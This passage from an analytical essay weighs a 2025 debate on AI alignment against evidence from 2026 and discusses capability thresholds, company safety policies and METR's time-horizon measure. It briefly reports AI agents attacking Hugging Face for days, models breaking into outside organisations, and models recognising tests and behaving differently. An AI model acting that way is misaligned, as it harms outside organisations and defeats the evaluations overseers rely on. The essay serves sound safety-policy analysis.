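The five authors agree that alignment is unsolved, that it deserves more research and that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls, such as limits on what a system may do, to help manage the consequences of misalignment. Kokotajlo's side accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment indispensable. A government can fund both alignment research and other controls for now. If a company asked to deploy a system that was well contained but possibly misaligned, the government would have to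 choose between the two views, and the right choice would depend on how capable the system was.

The essay also made predictions, and some of them already have evidence for or against them.

| Shared expectation in 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3 | Ahead of schedule on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6.2 has a listed score of 100% |
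| AI may still fail at everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, in 2029 | Plausible so far: GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on workflows with many steps |
| Before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research speeds it up, but not dramatically | Under strain: METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before |
| Before strong AGI, AI can't work alone for long periods | Under strain: agents attacked Hugging Face for days |
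| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and AI won't independently discover new science by then | No sign of strong AGI, but mathematics is a doubtful case |

Mathematics is a doubtful case because of two events in the autumn. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, followed a month later. Murphy and colleagues' median expert had given AI a 60 per cent chance of solving one of these problems, or substantially helping to, by 2040. If the proof holds up, that happened 14 years before the forecast's end date. But an Anthropic researcher worked on the proof with Claude, so it wouldn't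 show that AI can make discoveries independently.

Both sides have tended to underestimate AI's abilities, but they seem to have been right that it would remain unreliable at ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this combination, since they never thought high benchmark scores would make jobs easy to automate. The faster pace of AI research supports Kokotajlo's side. Companies haven't fully adopted even the easiest recommendation shared by all five authors, that information about AI's abilities should reach the public quickly. Anthropic, for example, cut more than half of the most informative evidence from METR's study.

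### Commitments tied to thresholds

People who disagree about how capable AI will become can also agree in advance on what to do if it reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of measured ability at which a developer or government has said it will act. Those who expect such a system soon want strict rules for it, and those who don't think it will ever exist can accept the rules because they expect them never to apply.

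OpenAI's safety rules include two such levels for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI first treated a model as High, as a precaution, in its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, the company said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

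OpenAI handled Astra differently because of the threshold, but still released it. Everyone else had little warning, since only seven months passed between the first High rating and the first Critical one. A hospital that began a two-year security programme at the first High rating would have been less than a third of the way through it when the Critical rating came.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards weren't adequate. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

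This condition is understandable, since a company that pauses alone might hand the lead to someone less careful. But if every company adopted it and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause. Some of the pauses of 2026 instead followed visible failures. After its models broke into outside organisations, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

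Governments could enforce thresholds that companies won't. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that had already been released.

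Whoever enforces it, a threshold needs a test that shows when a model has crossed it. The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

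METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though METR later cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent, and other estimates put the doubling time at about four months. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a test has only five tasks longer than that, one lucky success raises the pass rate on them by 20 percentage points.

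METR also reports the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, and this measure still has some room to grow. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel's median expert had predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. If this measure also doubles every four months, it would pass 8 hours in late 2026 and 16 hours in early 2027.

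The ceiling matters because a threshold has to come well before the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI becomes dangerous when its horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of work, and that the necessary safeguards take eight months to put in place. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double twice in that time, so the work has to start at

160 ÷ 2² = 40 hours

METR's current tasks can't reliably distinguish a 40-hour time horizon from a 16-hour one. Companies also use other tests, including the cyber tests behind OpenAI's ratings, but any fixed set of tasks stops being useful once models complete most of it. The results are even harder to trust when models recognise a test and behave differently.

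A developer can allow for this uncertainty by treating a threshold as crossed whenever its tests can't rule that out, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls on Astra in August. A developer with poor tests then has to be more careful. But a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to decide that it can rule the danger out, so outsiders should have a say in that judgment. They will also need harder tests, which take time to make. METR can't time a skilled person on a month-long task in less than a month, so it has to start before a developer needs the result.
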